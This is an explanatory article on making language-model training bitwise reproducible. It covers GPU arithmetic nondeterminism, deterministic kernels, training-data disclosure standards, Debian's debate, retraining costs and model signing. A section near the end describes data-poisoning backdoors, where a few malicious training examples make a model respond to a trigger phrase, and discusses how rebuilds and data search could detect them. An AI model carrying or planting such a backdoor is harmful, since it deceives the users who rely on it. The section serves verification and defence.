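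The choice of GPU kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, also matters. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library has many kernels for multiplying matrices, and they split up the sums differently. Other software uses an autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same autotuning search on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The search chose the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated it on one GPU, the choice changed for one of the nine shapes, because some versions were almost equally fast.

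Libraries choose kernels partly by matrix size, which depends on the number of examples in a batch. The result for one example can therefore depend on how many others the GPU processes with it.

The table above shows the effect of the parallel layout, which is how a run divides its work among GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains which divisions are harmless. If each GPU takes some columns of a weight matrix, it computes complete sums, so the number of GPUs doesn't affect the result. If each takes some rows, it computes only part of every sum and the GPUs add their subtotals, so moving from two GPUs to four changes the subtotals. Putting different layers of the model on different GPUs is harmless because it doesn't split any sum.

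The GPUs must also send each other these subtotals. According to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), how NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, combines them depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. A rebuilder with the right number of GPUs but different wiring could therefore get different bits.

Different chips can give different results even when they add in the same order. Many processors can calculate a × b + c either in one operation, rounding once, or in two, rounding twice. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 is 0.0088 if only the final result is rounded, but 0.01 if the product is first rounded to 5.61. Compilers for different chips choose differently. Apple's GPUs also replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The tensor cores in NVIDIA GPUs, which are circuits built for matrix multiplication,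 round their intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

Cooper and colleagues measured the combined effect by running seven matrix multiplications on three types of GPU, using NVIDIA's standard library in 32-bit arithmetic. Two of the types, the A100 and the L40S, gave different bits on all seven. Whenever the results from two GPUs differed, 88 to 99 percent of the numbers were different, though by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.

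Software updates can have the same effect. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a GPU's driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program loads. A new driver can therefore change the results of an unedited program.

### How small differences grow

A difference in the last bit of one gradient slightly changes a weight. The next step starts from that weight, so its gradients differ a little more, and the differences accumulate over later steps. Some parts of a model can also turn a tiny difference into a large one. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. If two subnetworks have almost equal scores, a change in the last bit can send the token to a different one.

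Rhyner and colleagues measured the divergence by training a model with 8 billion parameters (essentially its weights) for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same batches in the same order. With the manufacturers' ordinary software, the loss differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75 percent on educational web pages and 1.19 percent on source code, and the largest differences were 13 and 20 percent. Each step used only one passage of 4,096 tokens, so the losses were probably noisier than in a full-size run.

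They also changed the layout during training. A run that moved from one GPU to four after step 40 matched an uninterrupted one-GPU run until then and diverged at step 41. After further changes of layout, the gap reached 4.2 percent. A control run that paused at the same points but stayed on one GPU didn't diverge, so the pauses didn't cause the divergence.

These runs were more sensitive because they stored many of their numbers in only 4 bits to save time and memory. Before any training, splitting the model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in the 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit one. The lower-precision formats that developers are adopting therefore make training runs harder to reproduce.

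Software bugs and faulty hardware can also make runs diverge. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a run on about a thousand GPUs at ByteDance. At step 3,080, a race condition in a kernel, a bug whose effect depends on which operation finishes first, corrupted a few numbers on one GPU. At the next step, the loss differed from a correct run's by only about 0.00001, but the error then spread to most of the other GPUs. Engineers spent five days looking for the cause without success.

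Small numerical differences can produce noticeably different models. Yang and colleagues cite research in which retrained models changed their answers on individual examples that earlier versions had got right. But even a difference too small to affect a model's answers changes the digest that a rebuilder compares.

### Inference and reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab was studying inference, which means running a finished model. A chatbot's servers process several users' requests as one batch. Because the size of the batch affects the arithmetic, the number of other people using the service can change the answer to a question, even if the program always picks the most probable token. Research that Cooper and colleagues summarize found that differences in batch size, GPU count and GPU type could together change a model's accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 9 percent.

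The company solved this with batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. They slow matrix multiplication by roughly 20 percent. Rhyner and colleagues list a larger overall slowdown, with responses taking 1.6 to 2.1 times as long.

Inference matters for training because of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from its own answers. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually write the answers with one program, built for fast inference, and update the weights with another. Both compute the probability of every token. They run the same weights on the same text, so the ratio

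r = (probability in the training program) / (probability in the inference program)

should be exactly 1 before the update.

In practice the two programs use different kernels and layouts, so r is slightly off. Suppose the training program's probabilities are 0.1 percent lower per token on average. For a 2,000-token answer, the ratio for the whole answer is about 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or 0.14. Random errors would partly cancel out, but these are mostly in the same direction, because the inference program more often picks tokens that it rates higher than the training program does.

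In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) compared this mismatch with the effect of training. For tokens of similar uncertainty, the median mismatch was 65 to 96 percent as large as the median change from one training update. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter model with unmodified software, its score on a mathematics competition peaked around step 220, then fell from 34.3 percent to 2.2 percent by step 300. A common statistical correction didn't prevent this collapse. A run in which the two programs matched exactly kept improving.

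That is one model and one training recipe, but it helps explain why AI companies are now interested in bitwise agreement. They need it to make reinforcement learning stable and to find bugs, even if no outsider ever checks their weights. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another inference program, adopted the batch-invariant kernels soon after Thinking Machines Lab published them.

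### Fixing the order

The most direct fix is to make every run add numbers in the same order. This can be slow because parts of the GPU that finish early must wait to add their results.

FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode that does this, and Qiang and colleagues found that it can cut the throughput of attention's backward pass by up to 37.9 percent. Making the other operations in a language model deterministic usually costs little. They concluded that the attention penalty comes mostly from poor scheduling. Suppose four processors each have to add something to four shared totals, numbered 0 to 3. In the existing mode they may all start with total 0, so three of them wait. DASH, the researchers' system, staggers them instead:

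| Time | Processor A | Processor B | Processor C | Processor D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
| 2 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 | Total 0 |
| 3 | Total 2 | Total 3 | Total 0 | Total 1 |
| 4 | Total 3 | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 |

No two processors add to the same total at the same time, so none has to wait. The order of additions is also fixed, so total 0, for example, always receives them from A, D, C and B in turn. The real schedule is more complicated for models that relate each token only to earlier ones, because some processors then have less work than others.

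DASH made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast on NVIDIA's H800 GPUs. That speedup is a best case, while the 37.9 percent penalty is a worst case and may come from a different setting, so multiplying the two wouldn't give the remaining penalty. Both figures also cover only one part of a training step.

In October 2026, NVIDIA described a complete system for deterministic pretraining with Megatron Core, its software for training large models. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training.) Rhyner and colleagues report that making pretraining deterministic reduces its speed by only 2 percent. The determinism applies to repeated runs with the same configuration, but changing the batch, the layout or the type of GPU can still change the bits.

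vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to a reinforcement-learning tool, gives an idea of what such a configuration involves. It has users uninstall FlashAttention 3, turn on Megatron's deterministic mode and forbid nondeterministic algorithms. They also set NCCL to always combine subtotals by passing them around a ring of GPUs.

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with its V4 model by making the bits independent of the batch as well. Yang and colleagues describe three main changes. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library, so that the batch size no longer affects the choice of kernel. In the backward pass, each processor in a GPU writes to its own area of memory, and the program then adds the values from these areas in a fixed order. DeepSeek's compiler also avoids shortcuts that would change the rounding. The new matrix library reportedly matches or beats the usual split-sum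 method in most major cases. The description covers repeated runs and different batches, but not other types of GPU.

Zhang and colleagues arrange every sum as a fixed binary tree so that the number of GPUs can change without changing the result. With eight numbers, the program always adds neighboring pairs, then pairs of those results, then the last two. One GPU can do the whole tree, or two can do half each and then add their totals. According to Rhyner and colleagues, this method adds 22 to 63 percent to the running time.

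Fixed orders can reduce throughput far more when two programs have to use the same order. Zhu and colleagues found that the training program can lose up to 91 percent of its throughput because it has to avoid layouts and optimizations that the inference program can't match.

Researchers disagree about whether companies will accept such overhead. Qiang and colleagues write that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, while Zhou and colleagues consider full determinism too expensive, if not infeasible, for production. Both papers have coauthors at ByteDance. NVIDIA's 2 percent figure suggests that Zhou and colleagues' view is out of date for runs that keep the same hardware and layout, though it still has some merit for runs that change either.

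### The same bits on different hardware

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn fixed the order of arithmetic operations for a whole pretraining run and across several kinds of hardware. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 NVIDIA GPUs for about a month. Anyone can repeat a single step of that run on one NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a CPU and get identical bits.

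Adding numbers in a fixed order wasn't enough to make results match across devices. The team also had to forbid the combined multiply-and-add operation. Apple's GPUs already replace tiny numbers with zero, so the team had to make every other device do the same. In general, they make every device behave like the least capable one.

Training this way was much slower. Standard PyTorch software processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second on six machines with eight GPUs each, and 6.8 times as many on one machine. These figures exclude the time the real run spent computing a digest of the training state at every step. With that time included, the published speeds imply a ratio of about 6.7 on six machines. Partly for this reason, the team trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scored lower on standard tests.

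Another approach is to compute each sum exactly and round only once, at the end, so that the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. Programmers have long known how to do this with very wide accumulators, which have enough digits to hold every intermediate total. But exact methods can make matrix multiplication up to 16 times slower.

CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues introduced in November 2026, uses the fact that sums of 4-bit numbers are often exact. The format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two. Doubling the values turns them into whole numbers no larger than 12, so the product of two is at most 144. GPUs normally add these products in 32-bit arithmetic, which represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. If all the blocks have the same scale, a program can add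 116,508 products in any order without rounding.

Blocks with very different scales use up this margin, so CertiSum checks each sum. For two rows of whole numbers a and b, the sum is exact in any order if

Σ|aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

and the numbers stay within the range of the format. Computing the left side would take as much work as the multiplication, so CertiSum first tries an upper limit that is much cheaper, such as the total of row a times the largest number in row b, ignoring signs. For the rows (3, 1, 2) and (4, 12, 1), this limit is 6 × 12 = 72, while the true value is 12 + 12 + 2 = 26. Since 72 is already far below 2²⁴, the ordinary result is safe. If the limit is too high, CertiSum tries more precise ones and, if those fail too, recomputes the sum exactly.

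On the educational web pages, 24 bits were enough for 99.2 percent of the results. But CertiSum sends most of the work in attention and weight-gradient computation straight to the slower exact method, because the quick check rarely succeeds there.

With CertiSum, the AMD and NVIDIA runs that had diverged from the first step matched at all 200 steps, and so did the final weights and optimizer state. The run that kept changing its layout also matched. CertiSum adds 11.8 to 60.5 percent to the time per step with larger inputs, and up to 77.3 percent with smaller ones. With larger inputs, training with CertiSum was still at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training because 4-bit arithmetic is faster. The tests used at most four GPUs. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, but nobody has yet shown the method working in a long run on thousands of them.

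Unimatch, which Zhu and colleagues introduced the same month, deals with the mismatch between the inference and training programs in reinforcement learning. Where possible, it divides the work so that each GPU computes complete sums and the program only has to collect them. Elsewhere it converts numbers to integers before combining them. For example, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.13 become 50, 25 and 13, which add up to 88 in any order. The two programs can then use different layouts and still agree bit for bit. A training step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified software. The tests measured agreement between the two programs during one run, which does not quite establish that a second run would end with the same weights.

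The systems differ most in what has to stay the same:

| System | What must stay the same | What can change | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | GPU type and layout | Only the timing of a repeated run | Up to 1.28 times faster than the earlier deterministic attention |
| Megatron Core | GPU type, layout and batch | Only the timing of a repeated run | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | GPU type and probably layout | Batch size | Matrix library mostly as fast as the usual method |
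| Unimatch | Probably GPU type | Layout and batch size, between the two programs | From 2% faster to 4% slower |
| Open-1B | The original run's order of operations | Type and number of devices | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |
| CertiSum | The 4-bit format and its block structure | GPU manufacturer, layout | 11.8% to 60.5% with larger inputs |

### Conditions for an outside rebuilder

Developers can now make training bitwise repeatable with little overhead if they keep the same software, GPU type, layout and batches. They can also make it repeatable across different hardware if they accept a slower run. Because publishers may declare the build environment, even a run that repeats only on 1,000 GPUs of one type could count as reproducible. An outsider would find several of these conditions hard to meet.

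The original developer has to turn on determinism before training starts, because nobody can add it to a finished model. Donaghy and colleagues present Open-1B, from September 2026, as the first language model whose whole pretraining run others can check bit for bit. Outsiders generally can't reproduce the digest of an earlier model, even if its developer published everything.

The developer also has to record much more than a Debian .buildinfo file contains. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the GPU type, the driver and the connections between machines among the things that determine a model's weights. For most of the systems above, the record would also need the layout, every kernel that an autotuner chose, and every point where the run stopped and resumed on a different number of GPUs. According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch's deterministic mode is guaranteed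 to give the same results only within one release on one platform, so a rebuilder would also need the same release.

Old hardware is harder to archive than old software. Debian's snapshot archive can supply a compiler from 2005, but a rebuilder who needs 1,000 GPUs of a discontinued type has to find someone who still runs them, connected in the right way. CertiSum and Open-1B largely remove this problem, but only for models trained with them. A rebuilder also needs access to the same mathematical software. Donaghy and colleagues describe the library behind Open-1B as proprietary, and DeepSeek wrote its own matrix library.

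Finally, the original run may contain errors that no rebuilder can repeat. GPUs occasionally return a wrong number without warning, and Zhou and colleagues' system has detected more than 21 such errors at ByteDance. If one occurs during a month of training and nobody notices, every later step builds on the wrong number. Even an honest rebuilder with perfect records and working hardware would then get different weights.

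## Undisclosed training data and the cost of retraining

Even with a fully deterministic training program, a rebuilder needs everything that went into the original run. Most developers who release weights withhold much of it. A few publish nearly all of it, but repeating their runs can cost from tens of thousands of dollars to more than ten million.

### What counts as source for weights

Rebuilding a set of weights takes many more inputs than rebuilding a compiled program. An outsider would need:

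- the exact training data, in the order the run read it;
- the code that collected, filtered and deduplicated the data;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens;
- the settings, such as the batch size and the size of each adjustment;
- the random seeds;
- the software and a description of the hardware;
- all of the above for every later stage of training.

After pretraining, developers often train the model further on a smaller set of better text, then on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a mismatch in an early stage carries through to the final weights.

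Some of these inputs come from a process that nobody can repeat. If people chose the better answers, a rebuilder needs a record of their choices. If another model wrote the example conversations, the developer can publish the text, but outsiders can't check where it came from without repeating the process that produced it, just as they can't with a browser's performance profile. Zhu and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, small numerical differences can even change which tokens the model writes and then learns from.

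The software can also affect more than the last few bits. Open-1B did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design again with ordinary PyTorch and 16-bit numbers, using the same recipe and data order. The final losses of the two runs differed by about 0.2, compared with a final loss of about 2.6 for Open-1B.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of Swiss models released in October, shows what a generous release looks like:

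| Input | What the developers list as public |
|---|---|
| Training data | All datasets used, with fixed versions and licenses |
| Data preparation | An inventory of how the data entered the training system |
| Tokenizer | Yes |
| Training program | Their modified version of Megatron-LM |
| Later stages | The training framework, the data, and a checkpoint from each stage |
| Data order and seeds | No separate entry |

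Some of the information in the last row may be recoverable from the code. *SwaFlow* (2026), which covers another recent release, lists the data order separately.

### An audit of 41 releases

Most releases contain far less. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models against 24 criteria about pretraining. They classed 14 as open-source and 27 as open-weight, meaning that the developer published the weights but little of what produced them. An AI model scored the documentation first, and both researchers then checked every score.

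| Criterion | Open-weight models that met it (of 27) | Open-source models that met it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of data processing | 14 | 14 |
| Methods of data processing | 10 | 14 |
| Data that others can replicate | 0 | 14 |
| Access to the training code | 0 | 14 |
| Breakdown of the data by subject area | 0 | 3 |

The gap exists partly because the researchers grouped the models by access to data and code. But the zeros still mean nobody outside these 27 projects could attempt a faithful rebuild. The open-source models' perfect scores show only that the materials exist, since the audit didn't test whether anyone could reproduce a model from them.

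Developers sometimes become less open over time. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. Successive DeepSeek models scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3 out of 24. Meta listed the sources of Llama 1's training data and their shares, but its reports on later versions did not include an equivalent list. Even Olmo 3, among the most open models, lost points on how well it described the other models it depended on, which matters to anyone rebuilding it if those models wrote or filtered training text.

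### Why developers withhold data, and why published data decays

Some developers can't legally publish their training data. Hatta explains that training text may contain personal information or copyrighted works, and that laws that permit copying web pages for analysis don't necessarily permit sharing the copies. Publishing the data would also give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit.

Developers also have a competitive reason for secrecy, since the choice and mix of data strongly affect how good a model is. The risk of tampering is a weak reason. A public list of sources would tell attackers which web pages to alter before the next collection, but they can already guess that developers will use Wikipedia and other popular sites. Secrecy also does not fully protect the people whose information is in the data. Islam and Zaman cite researchers who recovered training examples, some with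 personal information, from a model's answers.

Rebuilding a dataset takes more than the name of its source. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but a rebuilder also needs to know which pages they kept and how they cleaned them. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses can change or disappear. A stranger can also buy an expired domain and put something else there. A rebuilder could detect these changes using digests of the original pages, but couldn't recover the pages from them.

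One changed page can prevent a bitwise rebuild. Open-1B's training text is a single stream cut into fixed windows, so if one document is a token shorter when fetched again, every later window shifts. A rebuilder therefore needs a stored copy of the text, much as Debian's rebuilders need the snapshot archive. Keeping that copy unchanged can conflict with privacy, because a publisher who deletes someone's personal information on request makes an exact rerun impossible.

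### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. As Hatta summarizes it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the data. The developer can keep the data itself private, but the information must be enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system from the same or similar data.

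The OSI chose this compromise because many developers can't redistribute their data. A stricter rule would have excluded models whose developers were willing to share everything the law allowed.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, objected that a description of the data fails the usual test of source code, which is whether it's the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the system. It also objected that the definition doesn't require developers to make the process that produced the model reproducible.

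The Conservancy is right when the goal is to check where weights came from. Two substantially equivalent models have different digests, and the difference could come from a slightly different set of web pages or from a hidden batch of malicious examples. Someone who rebuilds an equivalent model learns that the recipe works, but not whether the developer followed it.

### The unresolved debate in Debian

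Debian's developers face the same dispute as a practical matter, because they have to decide what to ship. The Debian Free Software Guidelines require source code for everything in main, the part of the archive that makes up Debian itself. While the OSI was finishing its definition, one participant in a Debian mailing-list discussion called models without training data "clearly incompatible" with the guidelines.

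In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed settling the matter with a vote. Under the text proposed in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model with a free license but without its original training data or training program couldn't enter main. According to an appendix to the proposal, almost no useful existing model would qualify. The appendix also described the paradox that one person could write a program like the text editor Emacs and define it as free in the early days of free software, but volunteers today can't easily train a large model.

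Aigars Mahinovs argued that the finished model is the source, because a company that wants to adapt a language model starts from the weights and trains them further. Someone who replied at length in May agreed that weights are enough for some changes but not all. This person thought that source should also let people see how a program came about, and that nobody can learn this from weights. They also worried about doctored models, such as one that a developer had trained to praise its own products. With the training data, people could at least find the cause of such behavior.

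Zacchiroli (2025), one of the two researchers who described reproducible builds in 2021, doubted that excluding these models from Debian would protect anyone. He argued that users would still get the models, probably through programs that download them automatically, while Debian's maintainers would have more work and users would have worse security. People who only wanted to fine-tune a model would no longer find what they needed in Debian.

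Mahinovs has a good point about modification, but it doesn't settle what counts as source. People can patch a compiled program too, and that doesn't make the binary its own source. Zacchiroli's objection is harder to answer, because if a rule sends users to an outside download site, the weights they get are still unverified, and there is one more place where someone could swap them.

Debian's past practice doesn't settle the question either. Pappacoda (2025), in *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, quotes Russ Allbery, who used to maintain Debian's package of the backgammon program gnubg. The package includes neural network weights without any source in this sense, and Allbery hadn't thought much about that at the time.

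Zhou withdrew the proposal on May 8, 2025, saying that the community wasn't ready to vote. In February 2026 Thorsten Glaser resubmitted a stricter one, under which anything made with a model's help could be no more free than the model. Someone replied that this would ban the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter. Debian voted that August on a different question, how to treat contributions that people write with AI. The strictest option in its *General Resolution* (2026) explicitly left out AI-related software. Help Net Security reported the outcome in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Debian still hasn't decided whether weights need training data to count as free software, so the team that admits new packages has to interpret the guidelines itself.

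Even a model with free training data would be awkward for Debian. In *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* (2025), a developer packaging llama.cpp, a program that runs language models, needed a model for testing. Rebuilding even a fairly trivial one from source would take dozens of GPU-hours.

### Two other disclosure standards

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades releases in three classes. The highest, Open Science, requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, mainly so that copyright holders and others can protect their rights. The European Commission's template asks providers to name their main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text.

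| Standard | What it requires about data | Why a bitwise rebuild isn't possible from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | Enough information to build an equivalent system | Similar data gives different weights |
| Model Openness Framework, highest class | The raw datasets | The original training need not have been deterministic |
| EU summary | The main datasets and domains | It doesn't identify individual documents or their order |

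Hatta also points out that, in the framework's highest class, a developer can disclose all 17 components and a rebuilder may still get different weights. Outsiders can at least inspect what is released in this class, whereas the EU summary mostly gives them a starting point for questions.

### Is reproducibility the new copyleft?

Hatta wants reproducibility to do for AI what copyleft did for software. Copyleft licenses such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) let anyone share and modify a program, but whoever distributes it must provide the source under the same terms. According to Hatta, this obligation mattered because the source corresponded to the binary, so anyone with the source could study and change what they were running. Training breaks this correspondence because no single input is enough to recover a model.

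Hatta adds that AI is weakening copyleft for ordinary programs as well. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days and replaced its copyleft license with a permissive one. An analysis found less than 1.3 percent structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well for the rewrite to be independent, and no court has ruled on the question. Hatta argues that if anyone can easily rewrite source code, the thing worth protecting is a verifiable account of how a system was made.

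Hatta therefore sets out seven requirements. Four extend ordinary reproducible builds to training: list every input, make the process deterministic, specify the hardware or compensate for it, and have independent parties publish their results. Two concern future systems that modify themselves, which would have to log each change and stay reproducible afterwards. Hatta calls keeping such systems reproducible an unsolved research problem. The seventh requirement is that the scheme be affordable, which means starting with small models.

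The history of free software doesn't fit this argument very well. The GPL dates from 1989, but Debian began working on reproducibility only in 2013. In between, programmers could read, change and compile copyleft code, but hardly anyone could show that it matched a particular binary bit for bit. A looser correspondence was evidently enough for modification, and the OSI's "substantially equivalent" standard requires something similar.

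Copyleft is also an obligation that a copyright holder can enforce, whereas reproducibility is a technical property. SolarWinds made its builds deterministic without publishing its source, and an AI company could make its training runs deterministic without disclosing its data. A license, law or customer would still have to require disclosure. Hatta proposes such a requirement for AI in public services, defense and medicine. Where exact determinism is impractical, Hatta would accept a match within a numerical tolerance, but that would not show that the two files are identical.

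The argument better supports using the two together. Copyleft never gave users evidence that a file came from its source, and they need that evidence more for weights than for programs, because a suspicious user can examine a binary with difficulty, but nobody can work out from billions of numbers what data produced them.

### Releases that disclose nearly everything

A few projects publish almost all of their inputs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The institute released its pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens and the larger pool it drew the mix from, along with the data for later stages, the code, the logs and all intermediate checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a release of similar scope for a model trained on AMD chips.

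Someone rebuilding Olmo 3 would still have to repeat a complicated training process. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers ran the second stage twice in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the resulting weights. In the first of the later stages, they tried four learning rates and kept the best. A rebuilder could skip the rejected ones only if the developers recorded which one they kept. Even then, the weights would differ slightly because the original run wasn't bitwise reproducible.

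Open-1B's developers released the data, the training code, a digest of the training state at each of the 80,957 steps, and a checkpoint every 100 steps. They derived all the randomness from a single seed, 42. The run was interrupted, and they completed it in seven segments, resuming from an earlier checkpoint each time. This repeated some steps, so they compared the new digests of those steps with the earlier ones. That was a real test of the method, but the same team performed it with the same software. An outside auditor would have to trust the team's proprietary arithmetic library or write a replacement.

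Outsiders have rerun parts of other projects, but they compared test scores instead of checking whether the weights matched bit for bit. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) reports training 1.7-billion-parameter models on two public datasets that the company Hugging Face had used to train models of the same size. The researchers used their own recipe and 300 billion tokens, while Hugging Face used 350 billion. On five tests, their models averaged 0.548 with one dataset, compared with 0.506 for Hugging Face's, and 0.549 with the other, compared with 0.541.

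These results support the OSI's view that published data lets outsiders build a comparable system. They provide little evidence about whether Hugging Face also trained its models on undisclosed data, because a handful of hidden examples could leave average scores unchanged.

Rerunning a model's evaluation is much easier than rerunning its training. Donaghy and colleagues downloaded a public checkpoint of an earlier Olmo model and got exactly the published score, 26.9, on a widely used knowledge test. Their result confirms the score, but not the developers' account of how they made the weights.

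### What a rerun costs

Ettinger and colleagues price their computing at $2 per hour for each NVIDIA H100, a GPU that many developers use for training. The table applies this price to four models. The GPU-hours for the largest, the original Apertus model, come from *Apertus* (2025).

| Model | Parameters | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | 1.6 billion | 32,000 | $64,000 |
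| Olmo 3, pretraining only | 7 billion | 214,000 | $430,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 32 billion | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| Apertus, pretraining only | 70 billion | 6 million | $12 million |

The second row is an estimate based on the published training speed of 7,700 tokens per second per GPU. It is probably too low, because crashes and other delays made pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model take about 25 percent more GPU-hours than its speed implies. The Apertus figure also leaves out failures and downtime. The Apertus developers think a realistic run would take 4,096 GPUs 90 days, which would raise the cost to about $18 million. They used a different NVIDIA chip, so the price per hour may differ.

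Open-1B is expensive to train for its size because its reproducible arithmetic is slow. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, ordinary PyTorch would have processed the same text on the same machines for about $9,400, but an auditor who wants matching digests has to use the reproducible arithmetic.

Training a small model can cost even less if the weights don't have to match bit for bit. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model trained in about 22,500 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards for no more than $5,090. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) estimates that a university could train Pythia-1B, an older open model, in 30 days on a $40,000 machine or in four days on a $250,000 one.

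By contrast, the Lucerne researchers could check Arch Linux's new packages on a refurbished PC. The volunteers and university departments that rebuild Linux packages could perhaps afford to retrain one small model, but not one with 70 billion parameters. This makes cheaper checks that repeat only part of a training run attractive.

### Poisoned training data

Even if someone pays for a complete rerun and every bit matches, the model may still contain a backdoor, because training data can be malicious just as source code can. An attacker who controls a small part of the data can make a model respond in a chosen way to a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few examples can be enough to plant such a backdoor.

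Open-1B makes it possible to detect backdoors that come from undisclosed data, because secret examples would have changed the weights and retraining on the published data would no longer reproduce them. But if the malicious examples are in the published dataset, retraining includes them too and produces the same backdoor. Arch's rebuild of xz matched the original package for the same reason.

Publishing the data at least lets people search it. Open-1B's mix contains 332 million documents, which would take one person more than 600 years to read at one minute each. The developers relied mostly on the filters of the four public collections they combined. Those filters select for quality and remove duplicates, so they may not remove a well-written page with a hidden purpose. Searching is more practical once someone has seen the model misbehave and knows what phrase to look for. Ettinger and colleagues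 say their release lets researchers trace the model's reasoning back to its training data, which could help with such a search.

Disclosing the training data also makes a clean repair possible. The Debian developer worried about doctored models hoped that people could find and remove the relevant examples and, at least for smaller models, retrain without them. Retraining would cost another $64,000 for Open-1B and another $2.75 million for the larger Olmo model.

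## Checking model weights without a full retraining

Few people who download a model will pay $64,000 or more to repeat its training. They usually want to know whether the file is the model that the developer published, a fine-tune whose maker disclosed what they changed, or a copy that somebody altered. Signatures and lineage records can settle much of this with only the computation needed for a digest. Evidence about the training itself is harder to get. It can come from trusted hardware, rerunning parts of the original run, or a cryptographic proof.

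### Signed models

A model is usually a folder of files. Besides the weights, it contains configuration files and a tokenizer, and changing either can change how the model behaves. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of them with one signature:

1. The signing tool computes the digest of every file and lists the digests in a manifest.
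2. The publisher signs the manifest, using either a long-lived key or a Sigstore identity.
3. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The user's tool computes the digests again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature against the key or identity that the user expects.

If the check succeeds, the user has the files that the publisher signed. If it fails, the user knows that something differs but not what. Converting the weights to a smaller number format, which many people do to fit a model on their computer, makes the check fail just as a backdoor would.

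NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of them is Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, which shows that NVIDIA published this copy. To find out whether it's identical to Meta's own release, they would need digests from Meta. IBM also signs some of its Granite models, partly to get feedback on the method, and its *Signature verification* gives the commands for checking them. The model hub Hugging Face supports an older kind of signature that lets developers prove they made a particular change to a repository, according to its *Signing commits with GPG*.

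Kaggle, Google's model hub, has tested a way to sign models without any work by the uploader. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the hub confirms the uploader's identity, gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore and signs the model during the upload. A transparency log records each signature. Users who know which account is really Meta's could then detect an impostor using its name. But because the hub would confirm identities as well as store the files, an intruder who controlled it could probably sign as anyone until the real owner noticed a false entry in the log.

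Signing doesn't stop a dishonest publisher, because the tool signs whatever files it is given. Even an honest publisher may sign the wrong file. OpenSSF points out that model hubs don't show whether an upload matches what came out of training. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests that the training workflow should sign the weights as soon as training finishes. That would let users detect changes made between training and upload, but the signature still wouldn't verify anything about the training data.

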